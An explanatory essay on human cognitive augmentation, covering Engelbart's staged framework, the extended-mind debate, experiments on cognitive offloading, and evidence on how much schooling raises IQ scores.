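# Human cognitive augmentation in stages: from notebooks and schools to brain implants, and how it compares with building artificial minds

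## What cognitive augmentation is, and where the idea of stages comes from

Cognitive augmentation is the use of tools, training or changes to the brain to help a person solve problems they could not solve unaided. It includes writing, schooling, search engines and AI assistants, as well as things people are still trying to develop, such as brain implants that improve thinking, genetic selection for intelligence and computer models of particular brains. People who want these later technologies often describe a staged path that began with the earlier ones, in which each stage is useful in itself and helps to build the next. The alternative is to leave human minds roughly as they are and build artificial ones that greatly exceed them.

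The clearest early statement of a staged path is Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for inventing the computer mouse, wrote the report with funding from the institute and the US Air Force. He wanted scientists, lawyers, diplomats and designers to understand the problems in their work faster and better, and to solve some that had seemed insoluble. These problems could last twenty minutes or twenty years.

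### The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart argued that people can do little with their innate abilities alone. Someone with ordinary senses, muscles and intelligence who grew up without cars or libraries cannot drive through traffic or request a library book. Organised training can teach that person to do both, in small steps that each depend on earlier ones. He thought people always learn and act in small steps, and that they can solve large problems because their culture has given them ways to break those problems into manageable parts.

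Engelbart sorted these ways into four classes. Artifacts are physical objects, including those that people use to handle symbols. Language, in his broad sense, is how a person divides the world into concepts and attaches symbols to them. Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work on a problem. Training is the practice that makes the other three usable. He called the whole system H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained.

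Engelbart's example of the system at work is writing an office memo. This takes planning, developing the subject, composing, producing the copy and distributing it, plus an "executive" ability to call on each of these at the right moment. A writer can do the first three mentally for a short memo, but needs drafts and revised plans on paper for a long one. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could sweep over lines of an old draft and copy them into a new one, which is close to what a word processor does. A writer who can rearrange text easily can begin by writing freely and organize the text afterwards, then manage more complicated files, then take on more complicated arguments. Because a small improvement in a basic step changes which more complex tasks are practical, he wanted to redesign the whole system together instead of one device at a time.

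Engelbart argued that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system rather than to the brain inside it. He compared the system to a computer doing something clever. A programmer can break the clever process into program statements and then into basic machine commands, and engineers can trace those down through storage units and logic circuits to transistors, but no single part contains the intelligence. It lies in how the parts are organised, and Engelbart thought the same was true of a brain made of nerve cells. A notebook and a good method then add one more layer of organisation to a person's natural ones. He was explicit that none of this raised anyone's "native" intelligence.

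The analogy makes it reasonable to ask how capable a person with tools is, and to treat that capability as something one can engineer. It doesn't settle how much of the capability belongs to the person, a point on which philosophers who defend the "extended mind" go further than Engelbart did. A sceptic can accept Engelbart's whole argument and still ask how capable the person is without the notebook.

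### Four stages

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* the history of human thinking has four stages, and the computer enters as the fourth.

The oldest stage is thinking with concepts but no symbols. For example, a man lets a door swing shut behind him, then pictures the person following him with hot coffee and sticky pastries. He foresees a spill, feels responsible, and throws an arm back to stop the door, all without thinking in words. Engelbart thought that this ability alone would be enough for primitive shelters, strategies of war and hunting, games, and practical jokes, and that human biology has stayed at this stage.

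Then people learned to use symbols to represent concepts in their heads. A shepherd with twenty-seven sheep can remember that number and count the flock now and then. Without numbers, the shepherd would have to remember what each sheep looked like and check that each one was there.

In the third stage, people manipulate the symbols outside their heads, with a stick in the sand or with pencil, paper and eraser. Engelbart was concerned here with how writing helps a person think alone, not with its value for communication. Michael Nielsen (2015), a physicist and writer, gives an example in his notes on Engelbart's report. Most people find it hard to multiply 427 by 784 in their heads, and far harder to multiply 721,269,127 by 422,599,421. Both become easy with pencil and paper, although the brain is the same.

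In the fourth stage, a person directs a machine that moves, stores and recalls the external symbols and transforms them by complex rules. Engelbart pictured an architect at a screen three feet wide who enters walls and floors, asks to see the building from the road, and learns that one window will reflect the morning sun into drivers' eyes in midsummer. He also imagined a reader who asks the machine to pull out every statement in a text that bears on one point of an argument.

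Only the first stage of this scheme is a change in biology. Number words, once learned, stay in the head and can be used anywhere, while pencils and computers help only when the person has them. The scheme therefore mixes two kinds of improvement that later writers often keep apart.

Engelbart also claimed that nobody can see far ahead from inside a stage. He wrote that a thinker who had symbols only in the head could not have predicted the bar graph, long division or the card file. If he was right, a new stage may well bring more benefits than anyone could list beforehand. But promises about the next stage would also be very hard to check in advance, and people could use his claim to defend an empty promise as easily as a sound one. Engelbart seems to have grown more careful about the history. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), a shortened version of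 the report, calls the progression "not necessarily historical". It is safest to read the stages as ordering abilities by what they require.

### A pencil tied to a brick

The stages rested on what Engelbart called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had held that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work as these develop. He also noted an objection to Whorf's claim, that when people often need a concept that is hard to express, their language will change to make it easier.

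To test his idea Engelbart could have given people a better tool and waited. He found it simpler to give them a worse one. Suppose that brains like ours had evolved in a world where the neatest possible writing tool was as heavy and clumsy as a brick. He fastened a pencil to a brick and timed the writing of a single sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." The times in *Augmenting Human Intellect* are these:

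| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 |
| Brick and pencil, normal size | 65 |
| Brick and pencil, large letters | 42 |

The brick made writing about three times slower, or about twice as slow if the writer gave up on small letters, and it tired the hand. Engelbart reasoned that in a brick-pencil world, commerce and government would keep records in a very different form. Long calculations and careful written arguments would take too much effort for many people, and fewer would experiment with new concepts. The symbols would probably evolve to need less movement.

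Engelbart measured handwriting speed, not thinking, and reported one time per method, from a writer who had not practised with the brick. He inferred everything about concepts, language and civilisation from the extra effort. This is plausible, since people do less of what takes more effort, but the size of the effect is unknown. The same table gives a reason for caution, because the typewriter was faster than the pencil by nearly the same factor as the pencil was faster than the brick, and Engelbart offered no evidence that typists think in new concepts. Taking away a tool that people have built habits around also differs from adding one that they have not yet built habits around.

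Engelbart claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for the hypothesis. Ted Nelson, in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974), treated the brick as a way to teach the idea of augmentation before Engelbart could demonstrate it, which seems right. By 1963 Engelbart had dropped the brick from this part of the argument and kept a thought experiment about a cheap pocket device that finds any dictionary definition in under three seconds. He asked how it would affect vocabulary, schools and people's readiness to explore other fields. Researchers have since studied these questions empirically.

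### Ashby and Licklider

Engelbart took the term "intelligence amplifier" from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Engelbart had at first rejected the term because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) describes a machine that finds answers its designer could not find. For Ashby, solving a problem meant selecting the right answer from many, and a small selection can set off a larger one. For example, a man who picks one of two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then finds that plumber among 50,000 telephone numbers makes a 15.6-bit choice. The human states what would count as a solution and the machine selects it, so Ashby's approach is closer to artificial intelligence than to the example of Engelbart's architect.

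The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a position between the two. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and meant the partnership for the time before then. Based on an Air Force study group's estimate, he put that period at fifteen years, but added that it might be "10 or 500".

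### Aids outside the head and changes inside it

Cognitive enhancement is the part of augmentation that changes the person's own brain or abilities, so the gain does not depend on an outside tool. Schooling counts as enhancement, and so would a drug that improved memory, but a search engine augments its user without enhancing them. The literature uses the term more loosely. *The Psychonauts' World of Cognitive Enhancers*, an article about drugs, quotes a definition that includes "internal or external information processing systems", which would make a notebook an enhancer. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* uses "enhancement" for both stimulants and brain-computer interfaces.

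The narrower sense is more useful because it can be tested by removing the aid and seeing what the person can still do. Whether the aid is inside the skull is a poor criterion. An electrode array sits inside the head, but if its benefit stops when it is switched off, it is more like a calculator than an education.

### How to measure a gain

Changes to the person are usually measured in IQ. An IQ test uses tasks such as vocabulary, number series and shape puzzles to compare a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD) at 15. The SD measures how spread out scores are. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, which for IQ means between 85 and 115. Someone who rises from 100 to 115 moves from the middle of the population to ahead of about 84 per cent of it. Researchers also use SDs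 for other tests. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average person ahead of about eight more people in every hundred.

About 1 person in 44 has an IQ at least two standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, and about 1 in 31,600 has an IQ at least four SDs above it, which is 160 or higher. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives one in a billion for six SDs and one in a trillion for seven. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people at the seven-SD level and calls this strong amplification, while weak methods would raise intelligence less.

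An IQ of 200 is between six and seven standard deviations above the mean, so we would expect almost nobody to score that high, even among billions of people. Ashby read too much into the absence of scores above 200 when he concluded that human intellect is as bounded as human muscle. We can learn from it how rare such a person would be, but very little about what a brain could do.

Psychologists take an IQ score to reflect general intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and *g* is the common factor that statisticians extract from this pattern. A person can raise their score without raising *g*, most simply by practising the test. Improvement on tasks other than the trained one is called transfer, so if training on number puzzles improves only number puzzles, there has been no transfer. In *FAQ why not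 develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen says that a key challenge is having good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all.

IQ is not a suitable measure of a person working with a machine. AI Impacts points out in *The range of human intelligence* that IQ is one of several measures of cognitive performance and that no general measure works across all possible minds. Test makers set their norms using people who work unaided, so a score earned with a calculator on the arithmetic section can't be compared with those norms. Studies of tools therefore report minutes saved, errors avoided or tasks finished, and there is no valid way to convert those into IQ points.

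A pencil and an edited embryo can still be compared using five questions. The first is how large the gain is. Here it helps to separate Engelbart's goals of doing the same work faster, doing it better, and doing what was previously impossible. The brick test measures only speed. The second question is whether the gain is general or limited to the task that was trained or assisted. The third is whether the gain lasts without the aid, which distinguishes enhancement from other kinds of augmentation.

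The remaining two concern the method more than the person. One is how fast people can improve it. Engelbart expected ordinary markets to move slowly, through small changes in equipment and habit. He argued that deliberate research could go much faster, partly because better tools would help the researchers build the next ones. The makers of a program can revise it in a week, while the people born with a genetic change take twenty years to grow up. The other is who can get it. Engelbart noted that some projects would have to rule out any change that needs extensive retraining, while others could allow years of special training, very expensive equipment or special drugs.

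## Writing and the notebook

Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, contains what is probably the oldest recorded objection to a tool for augmenting thought. Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth, who has invented writing, offers it to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little.

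Thamus predicted that writing would weaken memory, a claim psychologists can test. He also suggested that what people have only on paper isn't really part of what they know. Philosophers still disagree about that, and their favourite example is a notebook.

### A multiplication in the head and on paper

People can do more with writing in front of them, even if both complaints are right. Long multiplication shows why. To multiply 4,736 by 2,853 using the school method, a student works through the digits of 2,853 from right to left and adds up the results.

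| Step | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4,736 × 3 | 14,208 | 14,208 |
| 4,736 × 50 | 236,800 | 251,008 |
| 4,736 × 800 | 3,788,800 | 4,039,808 |
| 4,736 × 2,000 | 9,472,000 | 13,511,808 |

Someone who does this mentally has the most to remember near the end of the third row, when multiplying the 4 of 4,736 by 8. They need all four digits of 4,736, because the last row uses them again, and the 8 and the 2 from the other number. They also need the six digits of the running total (251,008), the three digits already found for the new row (888), the 5 carried from the previous column, and the 32 they have just worked out. That makes eighteen digits. With pencil and paper, they have to remember only three digits at that point, the 5 and the 32, because the other fifteen are on the page.

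Most adults can repeat back only about seven random digits. *Offloading items from memory* (Morrison and Richmond, 2020) defines working memory capacity as the number of items a person can hold at once in a highly accessible state. Several digits can sometimes form one item, as when someone practised at mental arithmetic stores 251 as a single number. Some methods of multiplying also need less storage than the one taught in school. But eighteen is still far too many for nearly everyone. Writing on paper reduces how much working memory the task needs, without changing the person's capacity. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task.

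### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers counted multiplication on paper as a case of thinking that takes place partly outside the head. According to a footnote, Clark's name comes first because he believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers start their argument with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argued that the implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and that the button differs from it only in being outside the skull.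 This led them to what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that if part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

To extend the argument from processes to beliefs, they compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the address there and walks to 53rd Street too.

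Otto's notebook explains his actions in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address. They rejected the alternative, that he believed only that the notebook contained the address, because it would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of his behaviour, which they thought "pointlessly complex".

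Clark and Chalmers considered three conditions crucial for Otto's notes to count as beliefs: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. They were less sure of a fourth, that he had consciously accepted the information earlier. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers.

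One objection to counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind is that someone could take it away. Clark and Chalmers replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that nobody says her beliefs disappear when she is asleep or drunk. Another objection is that Otto has to read his notes, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers thought this assumed what it had to prove, because reading the notebook brings in information from outside only if the notebook is outside Otto's mind.

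### Is the notebook part of Otto?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that this makes it part of his mind. They argue that a thing can be closely coupled to a process without being a component of it. They joke that, on Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also propose that whatever belongs to a mind must have meaning in itself, as mental states do, whereas ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because people have agreed to read them that way.

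Clark replied that he had never claimed the pencil thinks. A single nerve cell doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does, and a notebook could be part of such a system in the same sense. As for meaning, people can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for groups of things. The circles get their meaning from convention, yet picturing them is surely thinking.

This answers the joke better than the objection, because it shows that a notebook could be part of a mind but leaves open whether Otto's is. The parity principle can't settle that question either, since a critic can apply it in reverse and argue that if looking up an address on paper is not remembering, it still wouldn't be if the paper were inside the skull. In a doctoral thesis on the extended mind, O'Regan argued that the test of built-in meaning cannot settle whether tools are part of thought or merely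 make it possible, and that the debate had stagnated for lack of decisive arguments.

For augmentation, the dispute is about who or what has become more capable. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the notebook has improved Otto himself, and taking it away harms him much as removing part of his brain would. Adams and Aizawa's view implies that Otto is as forgetful as ever and that only the combination of man and notebook does better. Engelbart's account fits this second view, because he credited the gain to the whole system.

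Whether or not the notebook is part of Otto's mind, he finds the museum with it and doesn't without it, so measurements of his performance don't depend on the answer, though ethical judgments might. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. They also conceded that the abilities people carry with them everywhere are interesting in their own right, which is reason enough to test people without their aids.

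Clark has since applied the idea to AI. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of the technology. If he is right, depending on a new tool is not in itself a departure from normal human thinking, although a particular tool may still be a bad one. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) considers homes and classrooms full of networked devices that learn about the user and act in the background. The original conditions, such as trust, do not describe this relationship well, because the user never deliberately consults the devices as Otto consults his notebook.

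Software companies have also taken up the idea. In *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*, a Google employee who helped build NotebookLM, an AI tool for note-taking and research, writes that Otto's notebook partly inspired the product's name. The employee is endorsing the idea but also has a product to promote.

### Measuring offloading

Psychologists can measure how much people rely on an aid and how it affects their performance without deciding where the mind ends. In *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) compared two well-established tests. In one, people have to remember to do something later and can set reminders. In the other, they copy a pattern and can look back at the original.

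In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) gave the copying test to 172 students. Each pattern had twelve pictures of everyday objects. The tablet never showed the original and the copy together, so students could either memorise several pictures at once or keep switching back. Half of the students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. These students looked back less and did worse at copying, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test at the end.

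Offloading helps more when there is more to remember. When Morrison and Richmond gave people sets of letters to remember, writing them down helped most with the longer sets, as one would expect from the multiplication example.

In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) combined the results of many experiments to analyze average scores and how much scores varied between people. Offloading improved average scores more when experimenters required it than when participants could choose. The benefit was also greater in studies that tested the same people with and without the aid than in studies that compared separate groups.

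People who can choose may simply go without the aid some of the time, but this does not necessarily mean they use aids too little in general. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on how offloading habits carry over between tasks, cites evidence that people tend to offload more than necessary, and that they offload more if they were allowed to before.

Offloading also brought people's scores closer together. This effect was stronger in adults than in children, and stronger for remembering to do things than for recalling information. Burnett and Richmond did not register their analysis plan in advance, so choices they made during the analysis could more easily have affected the results.

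Some of the narrowing may occur because the tasks are easy with an aid. In one set of experiments, students who could consult their own typed lists recalled an average of at least 19.9 words out of 20, which left almost no room for their scores to differ. A notebook makes people more equal at remembering lists, but these experiments don't show whether it does the same for writing a legal argument or designing a building.

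### When the list disappears

Those lists come from *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025), which examined what happens when people lose an aid they trusted. Students typed two lists of 20 words and used them in the tests that followed, so they learned to rely on them. Then everyone typed a third list of 48 words, six from each of eight categories. The researchers warned half the students that they would not have this list in the test. The other half found out only when the test began.

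The students who expected to have the list recalled far fewer words than those who did not. The group averages differed by 2.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 2.44 in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who expected no list did better than about 99 per cent of those who expected one. Each experiment had only 40 students, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the second experiment, held in a laboratory, replicated the result of the first, which was held over Zoom.

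The students who trusted the list also did worse when they only had to recognise the words, so a poor search of memory cannot fully explain their forgetting. When Magen and Tomer-Offen mixed the 48 words with 48 new ones in the first experiment, these students recognised 68 per cent of the old words, against 85 per cent for the others, and wrongly accepted 20 per cent of the new words, against 11 per cent. In the recall test, they recalled words from fewer categories, and fewer words from each. Earlier experiments with short lists on a single theme found that people who offloaded still remembered the theme, so the loss may depend on how complicated the material is.

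Losing a trusted aid can therefore be worse than never having had one. In their review of the field, *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, Richmond and Taylor (2025) also conclude that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory alone.

But both of Magen and Tomer-Offen's groups typed exactly the same words, so the difference came from whether the students expected to have the list later, not from writing itself. Grinschgl and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, in which they forced some students to offload as much as possible. Those who knew that a memory test was coming could almost completely make up for the harm to their memory. In the second experiment, though, where students chose how often to look back, offloading harmed memory even when they knew about the test.

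Students usually take notes both to store information and to learn it. In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (2014), Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer found that students who took lecture notes by hand did better on conceptual questions than students who typed. They suggested that typists were copying the lecturer's words without thinking much about them. When Heather Urry and colleagues repeated one of the experiments in 2021, typists again copied more word for word but did not score clearly lower. It is therefore doubtful that the choice of pen or keyboard makes much difference to learning.

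### Whether the skill itself weakens

Thamus's stronger prediction was that people would lose the ability to remember, not just fail to remember what they had written down. People now make the same prediction about search engines and AI assistants. The closest experimental evidence concerns reminders. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports two online experiments by the psychologists Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm. The first analysed data from 108 students, who worked on a word task while remembering two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar when they saw a three-syllable word. Some had a prominent on-screen reminder of one instruction and had to remember the other unaided.

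Students given a reminder for one instruction almost never forgot it, but did no better on the other one, so the capacity freed by the reminder brought no visible benefit. When the reminders stopped, these students carried out fewer of the instructions than students who had never had reminders. In Fellers and Storm's second experiment, with 280 people, a more explicit reminder worsened performance on the other instruction.

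Fellers and Storm think that remembering unaided is practice, and that people with reminders miss it. This partly supports Thamus. But missing some practice during an online experiment is much less serious than losing an ability one already had. The experiments also used a new and rather artificial task, and did not follow anyone over months or years. Someone who has kept a diary since childhood may have had less practice at remembering appointments and more at other things, and experiments this short cannot show how the two balance out.

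## Schooling

Schools make children practise for years, whereas a notebook reduces how much its owner practises remembering. Mass schooling is the largest enhancement programme anyone has carried out, because governments made it compulsory. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. England raised its school leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and England, Scotland and Wales raised theirs to 16 in 1972.

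Schools mainly teach particular knowledge and skills, so it isn't obvious that they should raise IQ. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several ways they might. Knowledge can give pupils better strategies for remembering and reasoning, and lessons may exercise working memory more than a job would. Pupils also get better at taking tests.

The main evidence on how much schooling raises intelligence comes from *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018), which combined 28 studies of more than 600,000 people. It estimated that an extra year of education adds about 1 to 5 IQ points. It used "intelligence" to mean a score on a cognitive test and left open what the score reflects.

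### Separating cause from selection

People with more schooling do better on IQ tests, but children who do well on IQ tests also stay in school longer. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) found a correlation of 0.42 between IQ at age 11 and eventual years of education in a sample of Scots (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Comparing graduates with early leavers therefore mixes the effects of education with differences that existed beforehand. Researchers can't ethically take children out of school at random, so they use three substitutes for a randomized experiment.

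| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age at final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for earlier test scores | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| Changes in the school-leaving age | People from before and after a new law | 2.1 | 48 |
| Cut-off dates for school entry | Children of similar age in neighbouring school years | 5.2 | 10 |

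To control for earlier scores, researchers test people in childhood and again as adults, then check whether those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted. But a childhood test is an imperfect measure of ability. Suppose two children get the same score at age 10, but one is more able and had a bad day. That child is more likely to go to university, and will probably score higher at 34 even if university has no effect on scores.

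Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this error in British data that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used. They also corrected for a fault that biased the estimate in the opposite direction, which was that the adult test covered only numeracy and people who already had full marks could not show any improvement. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education, compared with the roughly one point that studies of this kind typically find.

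Laws that lengthen compulsory schooling avoid much of the problem, because they keep people in school whatever their ability. In Norway, different areas adopted the longer schooling at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared the military service test scores of more than 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year. Most pupils would have stayed on anyway, so researchers divide the change in average scores by the change in average schooling. If a law adds a fifth of a year to average schooling and 0.4 points to the average score, the estimate is two points per year. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error, so these estimates are imprecise. They apply only to people who would otherwise have left school earlier.

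*Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* cites a finding that an extra year of compulsory schooling in Germany had no effect on cognitive abilities later in life. One suggested explanation is that pupils had already learned the basic skills after eight years.

The entry-date method works because two children born days apart can start school a year apart. Researchers plot scores against age within each school year and extend the line past the cut-off date. If the children in the next school year score above that line, the researchers credit the difference to schooling. Cahan and Cohen used this method with over 12,000 Israeli children and found gains on all twelve tests. A year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

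There are good reasons for caution about the 5.2-point estimate. It assumes that the line would have continued as drawn, which is hard to check. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, but only 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study that had followed these children into adulthood, so the late starters may have caught up.

The most useful estimate for an extra year near the end of compulsory schooling is therefore about two IQ points, or roughly 0.13 SD. The gain from a year of university is probably smaller. Nobody knows how far such gains add up over a whole education, so multiplying two points by twelve years of school would be wrong. The studies measured extra time in school rather than better teaching, so they can't show how much AI tutors or drugs meant to speed learning would add.

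Genetic evidence also suggests that schooling raises intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment, because people inherit them by chance. It reports that schooling and intelligence each raise the other, and estimates that a year of schooling adds the equivalent of 2.4 IQ points. The method works only if the variants do not also raise scores in ways unrelated to schooling.

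The other evidence comes from identical twins who grew up apart. ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals* describes a 2025 analysis of 87 such pairs, in which twins whose schooling differed more had larger IQ gaps. Twins with very different schooling were about 15 points apart, roughly the same gap as between strangers. But this group had only ten pairs, and a family that gave one twin a better education may have given that twin other advantages too.

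### Whether the gain lasts

The gains from longer schooling seem to last much better than those from preschool programmes, which tend to fade by early adulthood. In studies of laws on the school-leaving age, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated a gain of 1.7 IQ points per year of schooling at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, a difference that could easily be chance. But in studies that controlled for earlier scores, the gain fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83.

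People who stay in school longer may get more demanding jobs, which may help maintain the cognitive benefit of schooling. If so, some of the lasting gain comes from what people do after they leave school.

Britain's 1972 law required people born on or after 1 September 1957 to stay in school until 16, while those born a day earlier could leave at 15. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) used this cut-off to look for effects of the extra year half a century later. They had more than 30,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers, though each main comparison relied on about 5,000 people born within three years of the cut-off. They found no detectable difference in brain volume, the area or thickness of the brain's outer layer, the condition of its white matter, or any of the many separate regions they examined.

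In the same group, people with more education did have a larger brain surface, but the result suggests that the extra schooling didn't cause the difference.

Since longer schooling seems to raise test scores for decades, the change in the brain may be too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect. Judd and Kievit also suggest that the brain may grow during learning and later return to its former size. The effect may also have faded in the 46 years before the scans. Only about 10 per cent of these volunteers stayed in school because of the law, compared with an estimated 25 per cent of the population, so a moderate effect on them would hardly change the average. The study is stronger evidence against a large, lasting change in brain structure than against any change at all.

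The same law may have reduced dementia. In *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.5 per cent of people born before the cut-off had a diagnosis by the end of 2022, and that the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower among those born just after it. When they converted this difference into the effect of a full year of schooling, the estimated reduction was larger than the original dementia rate, which is impossible. They attribute this to chance variation and trust only the direction of the effect.

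A study of 1.3 million people found no effect of a Swedish reform on dementia. The reform barely changed incomes, while the British law raised them and seems to have reduced strokes and heart attacks. Education may therefore protect people from dementia partly by raising their incomes and improving their health, without making their brains more capable.

### General intelligence or particular skills

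Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described *g*, thought that education mainly improves specific abilities and normally does little for *g*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested this with 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in 1947. At about 70, they took ten tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed.

The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised *g* and so raised every score that depends on it. In the second, it raised *g* and also directly improved scores on some tests. In the third, it improved particular skills without affecting *g*. The third model fitted best. It linked education to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to story recall. The other three tests all required people to hold a sequence in mind, and two also required them to rearrange it. An earlier study of the same group had also found no link between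 education and reaction time.

This is the best direct evidence that schooling doesn't raise *g*, but it comes from one group of elderly Scots whose schooling was not randomly assigned. The researchers also had to choose among three models that all fitted the data well.

Some evidence that schooling has broader effects comes from fluid tests, which measure reasoning, memory and speed without requiring outside knowledge. In the studies of leaving-age laws, scores on these tests rose by 2.3 points per year of schooling. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022), a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, reports gains in working memory, reasoning and knowledge. These gains did not depend on the children's family background or genetic scores for cognition.

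There is also some evidence that schooling improves spatial navigation, a skill that few schools teach. Coutrot, Kievit and colleagues (2025), in *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, used a mobile game in which players memorise a map and then steer a boat to checkpoints. Among about 41,000 British players, those born late enough for the 1972 law to apply did better than the earlier trend predicted, by the equivalent of 0.8 IQ points. This average includes many people who would have stayed in school anyway, so the gain for those the law kept there could be larger. But people who play a research game are not typical of the population, and geography lessons may have directly improved their navigation.

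None of this shows that *g* rose. Schooling could raise scores on many tests by teaching many separate skills, and most of the studies in the meta-analysis reported scores on individual tests rather than *g*. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob concluded that they could not settle the question. They also knew of no study that tested whether the extra IQ points themselves lead to better jobs or health, as higher IQ usually does. Schooling seems to improve performance on a wide range of tests, including tests of material that schools don't teach, but probably not by raising *g*.

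### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade through much of the twentieth century, or one standard deviation over fifty years. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise is easy to miss because test makers keep resetting the average to 100. Researchers measure it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, or by giving one version to successive generations.

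Schooling is an obvious possible cause of the rise, but if a year of school adds two points, schooling would have to lengthen by a year and a half every decade to explain all of it. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a 2026 study of more than 128,000 people over 50 in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, scores for naming as many animals as possible in a minute rose by about four points per decade, while basic numeracy scores rose by less than one. The gains were considerably smaller after adjusting for education and age, but some remained.

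Other proposed causes include better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families. Participants in *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discussed when each might have mattered. One noted Flynn's argument that nutrition had contributed little since about 1950. The same person roughly calculated that falling lead levels added perhaps five points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and early 1990s, and little afterwards. Smaller families might have helped most in the middle of the century. These are informal guesses, but they show how the rise could have had different causes at different times.

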